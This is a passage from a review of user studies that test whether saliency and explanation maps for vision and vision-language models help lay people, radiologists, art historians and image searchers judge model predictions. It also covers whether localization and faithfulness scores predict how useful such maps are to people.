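Im and colleagues recruited 43 people with some experience of machine learning and excluded one who had misunderstood the instructions. In the model-selection task, participants compared two versions of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, that were meant to detect trains and buses. One was trained on correct labels, and the other on photographs in which cars, vans and trucks had the label meant for trains and buses, so it learned to detect cars instead. After 32 practice examples, participants answered 15 questions about which model to use or which was more likely to be right about an image.

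In the counterfactual task, participants saw 12 photographs, each with a copy in which a large rectangle was blurred, and predicted whether the blurring would change the model's answer.

Some participants saw maps only during practice, while others also saw them during the test. Besides SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, Im and colleagues used an "oracle" map, which they drew by simple rules to indicate the right answer. For model selection, for example, it highlighted a vehicle if the model had detected a train or bus, and some other object if it had not. If this map didn't help participants, ordinary maps probably wouldn't either.

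| Map | When shown | Model selection | Counterfactual prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad | Practice | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM | Practice | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle | Practice | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad | Practice and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | Practice and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle | Practice and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

No map made a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. The closest to significance was SmoothGrad, which lowered accuracy in model selection by 19 points when used during the test (p = 0.010, against a threshold of 0.0083).

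The study had only about six people per group, so it could have missed a sizeable benefit or sizeable harm. The reported margins of error are about 9 to 12 points, but they match a calculation that treats every answer as independent. Each person gave 12 or 15 answers, so the true margins are probably wider.

The written comments suggest that maps can keep people from noticing a simple rule. When the model answered "no train or bus", blurring the image did not change its answer. Knowing this rule helps with half of the counterfactual questions. Among participants without maps, 83.3% described it, compared with 12.5% of those who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM and 33.3% of those who saw the oracle. Some people with Grad-CAM maps instead proposed more elaborate theories, such as that the model failed when a vehicle stood at a certain angle.

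The oracle map helped people describe the difference between the two models. Of those who saw it, 41.7% mentioned the false alarms for cars, against 16.7% of those without maps. Their choices did not become significantly more accurate, perhaps because they had to work out the rules behind the map from the practice examples. People may therefore need instructions to use a map, even one that contains the answer.

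### Letting users steer where the model looks

A fixed map doesn't let users test their own ideas about the model. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024), Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues let users choose which parts of a bird photograph a classifier should use and see how its prediction changed.

The classifier, CHM-Corr, retrieves the 50 most similar training photographs, divides the new photograph into a 7 by 7 grid and compares its patches with those in the retrieved photographs. It builds on convolutional networks and has no transformer-style attention weights, so "attention" here means the set of patches it compares. In one example, the model misidentified a cardinal as a summer tanager when using patches on the bird's body, but classified it correctly when the user added the beak.

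The 18 participants, most of them graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about whether the model's original prediction was right. The model had misclassified half of the photographs in the pool. One group saw five matching photographs with the corresponding patches marked. The other group could also select patches and rerun the model, and did so about twice per photograph.

| | Fixed explanation | Steerable explanation |
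|---|---|---|
| All decisions correct | 72.68% | 73.57% |
| When the model was right | 85.21% | 86.79% |
| When the model was wrong | 60.13% | 59.39% |

The overall difference was far from significant, and steering did not help people catch mistakes. Users seem to have treated a stable prediction as a sign that the model was right. When the original prediction was right, they made the correct decision in 90.80% of cases if the prediction stayed the same after their changes and in 75.21% if it didn't. When the original prediction was wrong, they correctly rejected it in only 52.55% of cases if it stayed the same and in 65.43% if the model switched to the right species.

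Some stable mistakes were inevitable, because no choice of patches could produce the right species if none of the 50 retrieved photographs showed it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the birds were mostly centred and clearly visible, so the model could usually locate them without help. Steering might be more useful in cluttered scenes. Every participant saw some kind of explanation, so the study compares steerable explanations with fixed ones and can't show whether either is better than none.

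### Recent studies with CLIP maps

In the 2025 Grad-ECLIP paper, Zhao and colleagues report a more favourable result. They showed 34 people photographs with two captions each and asked which caption CLIP would score higher. Participants answered correctly 67.6% of the time without maps and 80.0% of the time with Grad-ECLIP maps for both captions.

Practice could explain some of the improvement, because participants always judged the images without maps first. Zhao and colleagues chose this order so that the maps wouldn't influence the first round, and they rotated the images between conditions. The study didn't include random maps for comparison, so it's unclear whether the content of the maps mattered. Each participant judged only five images per condition, and the improvement amounts to about 21 more correct answers out of 170. The reported p-value of 0.032 matches a one-sided test, which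 only looks for an improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.066, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Still, maps could plausibly help on this task, because CLIP's preference between two captions can be hard to guess from the picture alone, and a map that depends on the text can show which parts of the image match each caption. The participants did not have to decide whether CLIP was right, so the result doesn't conflict with HIVE, where people could often identify the model's choice but not its mistakes.

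Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, studied whether people can tell which word a map belongs to. They start from the observation that text vectors for different objects overlap. For the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average cosine similarity between two names was 0.59. If "cat" and "dog" have a similarity of 0.6, the vector for "cat" is 0.6 times the vector for "dog" plus a remainder. For any method in which the map depends linearly on the text vector, it follows that

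map("cat") = 0.6 × map("dog") + map(remainder)

A map for "cat" can therefore highlight a dog even when the picture has no cat. The paper's correction removes the part of the text vector that it shares with a list of other words, then makes the map from what is left.

To test the correction, Bilgiç and colleagues recruited 200 people from 21 countries and used 50 photographs, each containing at least two kinds of objects. Participants saw a map without its prompt and chose which of two objects, if either, the model was focusing on. The maps came from five methods, including LeGrad and the gradient-weighted maps of Chefer and colleagues, applied to CLIP, SigLIP and an image generator. The correction significantly improved participants' guesses and raised their confidence and their ratings of the maps.

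Like the pointing game, this task rewards maps that point clearly to the object, even if the model did not rely on that object. CLIP compares the image with the complete text vector, including the part that the correction removes. A corrected map can therefore be easier to read but less faithful to CLIP's score. Participants never saw an answer from CLIP, so the higher confidence does not show whether they would trust CLIP when they should.

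### What carries over to transformers

The studies differ in the networks they used and in what they compared the maps with:

| Study | Model | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues, 2021 | Transformer layers on convolutional features | No map |
| Kim and colleagues, 2022 | Convolutional networks | Chance |
| Im and colleagues, 2023 | Convolutional network | No map |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2024 | Patch matching with convolutional networks | Fixed explanation |
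| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | CLIP | No map |
| Bilgiç and colleagues, 2026 | CLIP, SigLIP and an image generator | Uncorrected map |

The percentages from the convolutional studies can't be assumed to hold for vision transformers or vision-language models, because Grad-CAM's scores vary so much between networks. People's accuracy also depends on how difficult the images are and what kinds of mistakes the model makes. A newer model may make fewer but subtler mistakes, which would be harder to catch.

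The findings about how people read the maps are more likely to apply to transformers too, because participants see only the heatmap. People who expect a right answer when the relevant object is bright will probably do the same with a transformer's map. This can mislead them if the maps hardly differ between right and wrong answers, as was the case for the 2021 visual question answering model. In the newer models that Mann and colleagues tested, the sharpness of attention had almost no relation to correctness.

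The studies also don't show whether maps help developers find recurring errors, such as a model's reliance on chest drains. Im and colleagues tested only one specific fault, in which a model confused cars with buses.

### Quality scores for written explanations

Multimodal language models can also explain their answers in words, and these explanations can mislead people in a similar way. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) studied users who cannot see the image, as when a blind person asks a model about a photograph. In one example, a model answered that a photograph was taken at noon, citing the shadows and a clock on a building. The explanation sounded convincing but was wrong about the shadows and left out the time on the clock.

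He and colleagues calculate two scores to warn users about such explanations. For visual fidelity, a language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the image, and a second model answers them using the image. The score is the share of "yes" answers, which was 0.50 for the noon example. For contrastiveness, another model estimates how strongly the explanation supports each possible answer, with the answers masked. The score is the support for the chosen answer divided by the total support for all the answers. The explanation supported "noon" at 0.98 but also "afternoon" at 0.72, which gave a score of 0.57. The product of the two scores is about 0.29, so the user has reason to doubt the answer.

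In the user study, participants saw a question, the model's answer and its explanation, but not the image, and judged whether the answer was correct. The study used 100 questions from each of two datasets, and each condition had 30 participants and 300 judgements per dataset. One control group saw the explanation alone, and another saw it with a random score.

On A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that require everyday knowledge, showing people the product of the scores raised their accuracy at judging answers by 11.1 percentage points. They believed wrong answers less often, by 15.4 points, and rejected right ones less often, by 5.3 points. Because both errors fell, people had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. The attention maps of 2021 had not produced this improvement.

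The difference probably comes from how closely each signal tracks correctness. On A-OKVQA, the product averaged 0.30 higher for right answers than for wrong ones on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the relevance of the attention maps differed by only 0.01. He and colleagues tested this idea by showing participants scores of varying quality under the same label. How well the scores matched the model's actual accuracy explained about 60% of the variation in participants' accuracy. The same scores worked about as well when they were labelled "AI confidence".

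The study did not directly compare its approach with heatmaps. Its participants could not see the image, so they had more to gain from any reliable signal than people who could. They could also answer "unsure", and He and colleagues excluded those responses from the accuracy figures. By default, the fidelity score used GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, to check the explanation against the image, so part of the benefit may come from a second model's judgment.

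The scores were also less informative on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind and low-vision people asked about their own photographs. For GPT-4o's own answers, the product was slightly lower on average for answers marked right than for those marked wrong. He and colleagues attribute this mainly to the dataset's strict answer key, which marks some valid answers as wrong. Showing scores still improved participants' judgements on this dataset. However, the participants were not blind or low-vision users, and He and colleagues call for extensive testing with those users.

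## Studies with radiologists, art historians and people searching for images

A specialist can often tell whether a highlighted region is good evidence, so maps might help radiologists even if they don't help lay people. In 2023, Wollek and colleagues published an early test of this idea with three radiologists from a Munich hospital. One was a specialist with more than ten years of experience, and the other two were in their first and fourth years of specialist training.

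### Three radiologists and 160 chest X-rays

The radiologists looked for collapsed lungs on 160 chest X-rays, of which 110 showed one. The model was a Base-size vision transformer. Seventy X-rays had maps from the 2021 gradient-weighted attention method of Chefer and colleagues, and another 70 had Grad-CAM maps. The remaining 20 had control maps, ten made from the true outline of the collapsed lung and ten from random noise.

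The radiologists first judged each X-ray with only the model's prediction beside it. They then judged it again with the map and rated the map's usefulness on a scale from 1 to 5. The model was wrong about 70 of the 160 X-rays, compared with fewer than one in five in the whole collection, so the radiologists had many mistakes to catch. These are the combined results of the three readers:

| Model's prediction | Correct readings before the map | Correct readings with the map | Attention maps rated useful | Grad-CAM maps rated useful |
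|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected a collapsed lung | 162 of 210 | 165 of 210 | 47 of 90 | 46 of 90 |
| Missed a collapsed lung | 49 of 120 | 51 of 120 | 22 of 45 | 15 of 45 |
| Correctly found none | 56 of 60 | 56 of 60 | 11 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| False alarm | 70 of 90 | 70 of 90 | 19 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| All | 337 of 480 | 342 of 480 | 99 of 210 | 82 of 210 |

The radiologists rated the attention maps useful in 47% of readings and the Grad-CAM maps in 39%. Across all maps, the radiologists' sensitivity, the share of collapsed lungs they found, rose from 64% to 65%. Their specificity, the share of X-rays without a collapse that they judged correctly, stayed at 84%.

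With attention maps, the number of correct detections rose from 83 to 86 of 135. Grad-CAM maps brought no improvement, so at least two of the five additional detections came from the 20 control X-rays, which had only 60 readings. Relative to the number of readings, detections therefore rose at least as much with the control maps as with the attention maps.

A gain of three readings is too small to support a conclusion. Even if only three decisions changed, all for the better, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.25, and any changes that cancelled each other out would weaken the evidence further. The readers also saw each X-ray twice, and a second look may be enough to notice a faint line. A control group that looked twice without a map would have shown how many detections the second look adds. Wollek and colleagues write that the maps improved the readers' sensitivity, but they do not claim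 that the result is statistically significant, and they call for a study with more participants.

The radiologists found 77% of the collapses that the model had detected but only 41% of those it had missed. Wollek and colleagues suspect that the model's wrong predictions influenced the radiologists, but the missed cases may also have been harder for anyone to see. The study had no readings without the model's prediction to test which explanation is right. The maps made little difference, and the radiologists rejected no more false alarms with them than without.

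X-rays that the model got wrong account for 14 of the 17 additional "useful" ratings for attention maps. A map might seem useful on a false alarm because it shows that the model relied on poor evidence, but then one would expect the readers to reject more false alarms. Each X-ray had only one kind of map, so some of the difference in ratings may come from the X-rays themselves.

The controls are hard to interpret because Wollek and colleagues do not report a separate result for the random maps. Their table has a single row for 20 "artificial" maps, which the radiologists rated useful in 19 of 30 readings when the model had detected the collapse and in 4 of 30 when it had missed it. The true outline should help most when the model has missed the disease, so the maps for the missed cases may have been the random ones. If so, the radiologists could recognize a meaningless map, but they rated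 even the true outline useful in only 63% of readings.

### Finding the chest tubes

The maps were more informative about the model's faults. Wollek and colleagues found that both methods sometimes highlighted a chest tube instead of the collapsed lung. Other maps highlighted fluid around the lung, shadows or the diaphragm. In a discussion after the study, the radiologists said the maps had helped them judge the model's strengths and weaknesses, including its reliance on tubes.

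Finding such a fault is different from making a better diagnosis. A developer who sees the tube highlighted in several dozen maps has reason to suspect the training data and can compare the model's accuracy on X-rays with and without tubes. A radiologist who knows about the fault has reason to discount a positive prediction when a tube is visible, but this knowledge doesn't help them find an untreated collapsed lung that the model missed.

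Chest tubes are also an easy case, because they are clearly visible and earlier researchers had already described the problem. If a model relied on a slight difference in brightness between images from two hospitals' scanners, the map might highlight ordinary lung tissue and nobody would notice anything wrong.

### Later evidence from radiology

Later studies have mostly used maps from other kinds of networks or tested whether the maps look right. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, one radiologist checked, in a blinded comparison, whether maps of 3D scans pointed to the lesion. Of 150 Grad-CAM maps from a convolutional network, 37 highlighted the correct slice of the scan, and none pointed accurately to the core of the lesion. The paper reports better results for its transformer's attention maps, but the radiologist judged only where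 the maps pointed and did not use them to make diagnoses.

*Is our attention misplaced?* compared attention rollout maps with radiologists' annotations and reported that the two agreed on 94.7% of pixels in chest X-rays and 97.0% in mammograms. This score counts pixels left unmarked in both as agreement. If a lesion fills 3% of an image, an empty map would agree with the annotation on 97% of the pixels.

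Seven radiologists were much more critical in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of a model that diagnoses a muscle disease. They said the highlighted regions were too broad and often in the wrong place, and that the colour scales were misaligned. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it.

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) measured the decisions of 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 20 cases in each of four conditions: the model's suggestion alone, or the suggestion with a Grad-CAM map, a written explanation, or both. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. The model's image encoder was a convolutional network.

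Written explanations made the participants rely too much on the model. Adding a map reduced this overreliance, and the combination was the most useful explanation. Three radiologists had rated how much correct medical information each explanation contained. Explanations with many errors made participants doubt correct suggestions, and explanations that sounded accurate made wrong suggestions more convincing. In one case, the model wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and participants who saw the highly rated explanations tended to agree with it.

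AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 mammography study that also found that wrong AI recommendations influenced experts. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations unaided, then with AI, then with AI and Grad-CAM heatmaps. At least a month passed between phases, which limited what the radiologists could remember, but the heatmaps always came last.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested, without human readers, whether saliency maps differ between correct and incorrect predictions. They trained a convolutional network and a Base-size vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them at that hospital, at Stanford, and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models reported were wrong, depending on the model and the site.

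For each reported finding, the researchers divided the share of the map that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the map, the score is 1.5. An evenly spread map scores 1, and the transformer's Grad-CAM maps came close, with medians of 0.98 to 1.21. The score was barely better than chance at separating the transformer's right findings from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.54 at the three sites. At the training hospital, its AUROC was 0.524, compared with 0.660 for the distance between the model's output and its decision threshold. Adding the map score to a detector based on the model's confidence raised the detector's AUROC on reported findings by at most 0.011, even at the upper end of the margin of error.

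These results rule out checking whether the map highlights the chest as a way to tell the model's right findings from its wrong ones. A radiologist might still notice problems that this check misses. For example, a map that highlights a chest tube would score well because the tube lies inside the chest. Grad-CAM was also a weak method for this transformer. Its brightest point fell inside the radiologists' outline for only 38% of the findings in the Stanford benchmark, compared with 58% for the convolutional network and 89% when radiologists marked a point themselves. LIME and SHAP, two methods that explain predictions by changing the input, did no better at separating the transformer's right and wrong findings. The test did not include gradient-weighted attention, the method used in the Munich study.

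### Seven CLIP methods on paintings

Art historians use CLIP to search large collections of pictures, although it was trained mostly on photographs. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History*, Stefanie Schneider tested whether seven mapping methods could locate the people, attributes and symbols that matter in paintings. She used the test images from two collections, IconArt and ArtDL. IconArt has ten classes, including angels and the Crucifixion, and ArtDL has 59, mostly saints and the objects that identify them.

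For each label, Schneider kept the part of the map above a threshold and drew the smallest box around its largest connected region. A box counted as correct if its intersection over union with the annotated box was at least 0.3, or 0.5 in a stricter version. Each method used the threshold that gave it the best result on the test images, so the figures are probably somewhat higher than a user could expect on new paintings. These are the results at the lenient level:

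| Method | IconArt, all boxes | IconArt, small | IconArt, large | ArtDL, all boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP Surgery | 28.8% | 8.6% | 66.2% | 52.3% |
| LeGrad | 27.2% | 8.5% | 64.4% | 43.8% |
| ScoreCAM | 24.1% | 4.3% | 62.3% | 35.6% |
| gScoreCAM | 23.4% | 6.8% | 60.2% | 38.2% |
| LayerCAM | 17.8% | 4.2% | 46.9% | 24.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 15.8% | 2.8% | 44.3% | 24.2% |
| Grad-CAM | 13.9% | 6.7% | 25.1% | 26.8% |

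Object size mattered more than the choice among the best methods. Objects that fill less than 1% of the picture make up 46% of the labels in IconArt but only 19% in ArtDL, which explains part of the difference between the collections. At the stricter level, even CLIP Surgery found only 14.8% of the boxes in IconArt. A painting's meaning often depends on small details, such as a lily or a jar of ointment that may identify a saint.

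LeGrad ran on a vision transformer, while the other six methods ran on a large convolutional version of CLIP. The ranking therefore reflects differences between encoders as well as methods, and CLIP Surgery's lead might not hold on the transformer. The transformer used patches of 32 by 32 pixels. At CLIP's usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, each patch covers about 2% of the picture, so a small object fills less than half a patch. LeGrad still found about as many small objects as CLIP Surgery.

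Performance varies widely between concepts, which the averages don't show. On ArtDL, LeGrad located the baby Jesus in 76.8% of cases and CLIP Surgery in 48.2%. CLIP Surgery did better on large figures of Mary in IconArt, with 85.8% against 76.6%. The averages also depend mostly on common classes. Beards, angels and nudity account for 59% of the labels in IconArt and Saint Sebastian for less than 2%, so a method can have a good average without locating the subjects that require knowledge of art history.

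### A survey of people trained in art history

In the summer of 2025, Schneider surveyed 33 students from two German universities. Their average age was 42. Most had only basic training in art history, such as an introductory course, and about one in six described themselves as advanced or expert.

The survey covered seven artworks with two concepts each, such as "snake" and "arm outstretched" for Franz von Stuck's *Adam and Eve*. Participants used the mouse to mark the regions they considered relevant to a concept. They then saw all seven maps and ranked them by how well they matched those regions. The rankings therefore don't measure how well the maps reflect CLIP's behaviour. Participants also didn't search for anything or judge an answer from CLIP.

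CLIP Surgery, LeGrad and ScoreCAM had the best average ranks, and Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM had the worst. Participants with more training slightly preferred LeGrad to CLIP Surgery, but differences between levels of expertise weren't statistically significant. Requiring complete rankings would have excluded 38% of the participants, so Schneider filled in the missing ranks with a statistical procedure.

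She measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and 0 if there is no agreement. It was 0.83 for the flowers in Monet's *Japanese Footbridge*, 0.71 for von Stuck's snake and 0.62 for "left foot" in Ingres's *Oedipus and the Sphinx*. Agreement was low for "lustful" in a portrait of a musician and for the Sphinx, which is visible but apparently harder to outline.

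High agreement doesn't mean that the maps were good, since people can agree on which of seven poor maps is the least bad. A map could also rank highly because it left out the same things as the participants, as the left foot example shows. Ingres painted three left feet: Oedipus's, the Sphinx's in the shadows, and a severed one at the bottom edge. Participants mostly marked only the most obvious foot, and the maps missed the Sphinx's foot too.

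Participants also made mistakes that specialists would probably avoid. In Botticelli's *Lamentation*, many marked the women at Christ's head and feet as the Virgin Mary, although Christ lies in Mary's lap. In Petrus Christus's *A Goldsmith in his Shop*, few marked the red wedding girdle on the ledge, and more marked the belt around the woman's hips. Those participants would have given a low rank to a map that correctly located the girdle.

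The maps for "thief" in Antonello da Messina's *Calvary* failed in a different way. ScoreCAM and gScoreCAM responded weakly to the two thieves beside Christ, and LeGrad highlighted only the feet of one of them. Schneider concludes that CLIP has no concept of a thief that transfers to such scenes, and that no mapping method can show what the model doesn't represent. This is plausible, because crucifixions are rare in CLIP's training data and "thief" more often means a burglar. But the maps could also look like this if the methods failed to show what CLIP uses. Covering the two figures and measuring whether the image's similarity to "thief" falls would help distinguish these explanations.

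Schneider warns that an easily readable map can be misleading and recommends using the maps as starting points for further interpretation. This is realistic for art historians because they can check a map against the painting and its written sources.

### Explaining why two images match

Researchers tested maps for image search before CLIP existed. In *Why do These Match?*, Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019) studied models that score how similar two images are. The score depends on both images, so the same ring may match a necklace because of its colour and a bracelet because of its shape. To make a map, the researchers kept one image fixed, used RISE to hide random parts of the other, and recorded how the similarity score changed.

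A map can highlight the whole ring without showing that its colour was what mattered. The researchers therefore added a word such as "golden", which their method, SANE, chose as the attribute that best explained the match. They tested both kinds of explanation on 59 people, who saw an image A and guessed whether the model considered B or C the better match. Separate groups saw different explanations, and one group saw random maps. These are five of the seven conditions:

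| Explanation | Correct guesses, fashion | Found it helpful | Correct guesses, animals | Found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | – | 42.0% | – |
| Random maps | 66.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Real maps | 56.7% | 100.0% | 53.8% | 87.5% |
| SANE attribute | 68.9% | 66.7% | 61.3% | 87.5% |
| Real maps and SANE attribute | 70.0% | 55.6% | 52.5% | 62.5% |

On fashion images, the group with real maps guessed less accurately than the group without maps, although everyone who saw the real maps called them helpful. On animal images, accuracy was 11.8 points higher with real maps than without maps, but it was also 8 points higher with random maps.

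Each person answered ten questions, so each condition had about 84 answers. Even if the answers were all independent and came from a single dataset, the margin of error on a difference between two conditions would be about 15 points. The lower accuracy on fashion images and the higher accuracy with attributes could therefore both be due to chance. Plummer and colleagues used convolutional models, including an 18-layer ResNet for the animals, so the study is mainly interesting for its design. Few later studies have included random maps as a control.

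### Image search with InfoCIR

Dravilas, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *InfoCIR*, added an explanation map for CLIP to a working image search tool. Users search with an image and a text that describes a change to it, such as a photograph of a green apple and the words "a red apple". The map, adapted from Grad-ECLIP, highlights the regions that influenced the similarity between the query and an image. Other panels show common labels among the results, the influence of each word in the query, and alternative wordings suggested by a language model.

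Eight master's students in artificial intelligence started from a realistic picture of a porcupine or a Boston terrier and had five minutes to bring a particular cartoon-like picture of the same animal into the top three search results.

| | Basic search | Full InfoCIR |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who succeeded | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Average time | 277 seconds | 133 seconds |
| Average number of queries | 7.4 | 3.3 |

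Seven of the eight participants were faster with InfoCIR, but practice could explain some of the improvement. The researchers swapped the two animals between the groups but had everyone use the basic search first. Participants may have learned during the first task that the name of a species works better than a description.

The tool's main feature also closely matches the measure of success. Once the target appears among the ten results, a user can click on it and ask the language model for wordings that would move it up. By then the user has already found the picture and only has to improve its rank. The one participant who failed with InfoCIR never got the target into the top ten.

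Because participants used all the panels together, the study can't measure the map's separate effect. Their comments suggest the map helped little with the search itself. Five of the eight chose the suggested wordings as the most helpful feature. Participants often used the map afterwards to check whether the system had focused on the main object. One said the map took too much time, and another said it made the model's focus clearer but didn't help with changing the prompt.

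The chart of common labels was more helpful for that. It led one participant to replace "small black and white dog" with "Boston Terrier", which improved the results. The participant could hardly have got this idea from a map, because the maps for both phrases could highlight the same dog.

### What each group needed

The radiologists needed a precise location and some warning when the model was wrong. The Munich maps were often too coarse to give a precise location. Averaged over different thresholds, only 16% of the area highlighted by the attention maps lay inside the outline of the collapsed lung, compared with 11% for Grad-CAM. The maps probably highlighted some of the area outside the outline because the model relied on tubes.

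Art historians have more time for each picture than radiologists do, and can investigate an odd map. The maps could locate a large figure or a snake, but they were unreliable for small attributes and concepts with no fixed appearance.

People searching for images under time pressure mainly needed better search terms. A heatmap can show them that the model matched the wrong object, but they still have to work out what to type next.

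## Whether test scores and user ratings predict usefulness

Developers of explanation maps usually use automatic scores to compare methods, because a user study takes more time and money. This works only if the methods that score well also help people most. Researchers could also replace a user study by measuring how well the maps agree with human attention or by asking people which maps they prefer. Most experiments on these substitutes used convolutional networks, so they are more informative about the measures than about any particular map for transformers.

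### Localization scores

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay users to judge whether a ResNet-34 had labelled photographs correctly. Users saw each photograph with the network's label and its confidence in that label. Some groups also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that keeps the label's score highest. Another group saw heatmaps from a separate program that finds the most conspicuous object without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that most resembled the one being judged.

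| Users saw | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three training examples | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, users' performance did not differ significantly among the three kinds of heatmap, and users did better with training examples than with either Grad-CAM or the object finder. On dog breeds, users shown training examples or extremal perturbation did significantly worse than those shown only the model's confidence.

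The mix of images was unusual, however. The network had labelled only a third of them correctly, and another third contained adversarial noise, faint changes designed to make the network fail. A user who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group achieved on dogs. Users shown explanations tended to accept more labels, except those shown the object finder's map. When most labels are wrong, accepting more of them lowers accuracy even if users are no worse at telling right labels from wrong ones.

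For the photographs without adversarial noise, Nguyen and colleagues also weighted the results by how often easy and hard images occur in practice. They compared users with a simple rule that accepts a label whenever the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.8% of the time, users shown only the network's confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and users shown heatmaps were right up to 88.8% of the time. All three kinds of heatmap beat the rule by about 6 to 8 points, including the one that did not depend on the classifier, so the maps may have helped simply by drawing attention to the main object. On dog breeds, the rule was right 81.1% of the time. Users shown heatmaps did worse than that, while those shown training examples did slightly better, at 82.9%.

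To test whether localization scores predict such decisions, the researchers took 150 correctly labelled photographs from each dataset. They compared users' accuracy on each photograph with the map's result in the pointing game, its IoU with the labelled box, and a pass-or-fail version of IoU. The correlations were 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, so the best score accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. The correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dogs and for extremal perturbation on both datasets.

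Two features of this test probably weakened the correlations. Some pairs of photograph and map had answers from only two users, which makes accuracy per photograph very noisy. Every label in this part was right, so accuracy only measured how often users accepted a label, and a map that helped people reject wrong labels would not have scored higher for it. Even so, the result gives developers no reason to choose a method by its localization score.

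In a small follow-up with 11 machine learning researchers familiar with the methods, the six given training examples were again more accurate than the five who used Grad-CAM (76.7% versus 68.0%).

### Faithfulness scores

A faithfulness score might predict usefulness better than a localization score, because only the faithfulness score is meant to measure what the model relied on. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this with 1,150 online participants, of whom about 240 per task passed the screening. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images shown without maps. Each person studied the examples with one kind of explanation map, with no map, or with a control map that highlighted conspicuous places without using the model.

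In the first task, the model had learned to tell wolves from huskies by the background, such as snow or grass. The second used leaves from two plant families that people can't distinguish by shape. In the third, an ImageNet network had to tell kit foxes from red foxes, which it often confused. For the wolves and foxes, half of the models' answers shown were wrong, so participants could not succeed just by naming the animal.

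Colin and colleagues measured usefulness by dividing participants' accuracy with maps by accuracy without them. For the wolves, accuracy averaged 82.5% with Grad-CAM and 61.6% without maps, so Grad-CAM's usefulness score was 1.34.

| Map | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
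| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the wolves, while plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly with the leaves. No method helped with the foxes. The control map barely helped in any task, so the gains can't come merely from having a heatmap.

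The deletion score did not predict these results. In the two tasks where maps helped, some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful by that score. The evidence is limited because the comparison covers only six methods and three tasks, regardless of the number of participants, and because deletion scores from different models aren't directly comparable. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that a better deletion score means a more useful map.

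Colin and colleagues also measured the maps' complexity by how well they compressed as JPEG files. Simpler maps were more useful in the wolf task, but the results for the leaf task were inconclusive.

For lay users, a substitute would not save much money. Testing one more method on one of these tasks costs about $50.

### The best scores and the best results

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared more scores in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*. Their analysis included 166 graduates in information or communication technology, who each saw maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three images with their maps and estimated what percentage of the class's images a ResNet-50 classified correctly. They then predicted which of six further images the model would classify correctly.

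| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, lower is better | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion, higher is better | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of map inside the box, higher is better | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |

Guided backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven mathematical scores, but Grad-CAM users estimated the network's accuracy significantly better than users of guided backpropagation or LIME. They also predicted the network's results on single images significantly better than LIME users did. The differences were small. No group worked without maps, so the study can't show whether Grad-CAM helped at all.

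When Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's higher layers in 2018, guided backpropagation's maps barely changed. These maps consist mostly of edges. Blackening edge pixels all over a photograph may stop the network from recognizing it, which would improve the deletion score even if the map was unfaithful.

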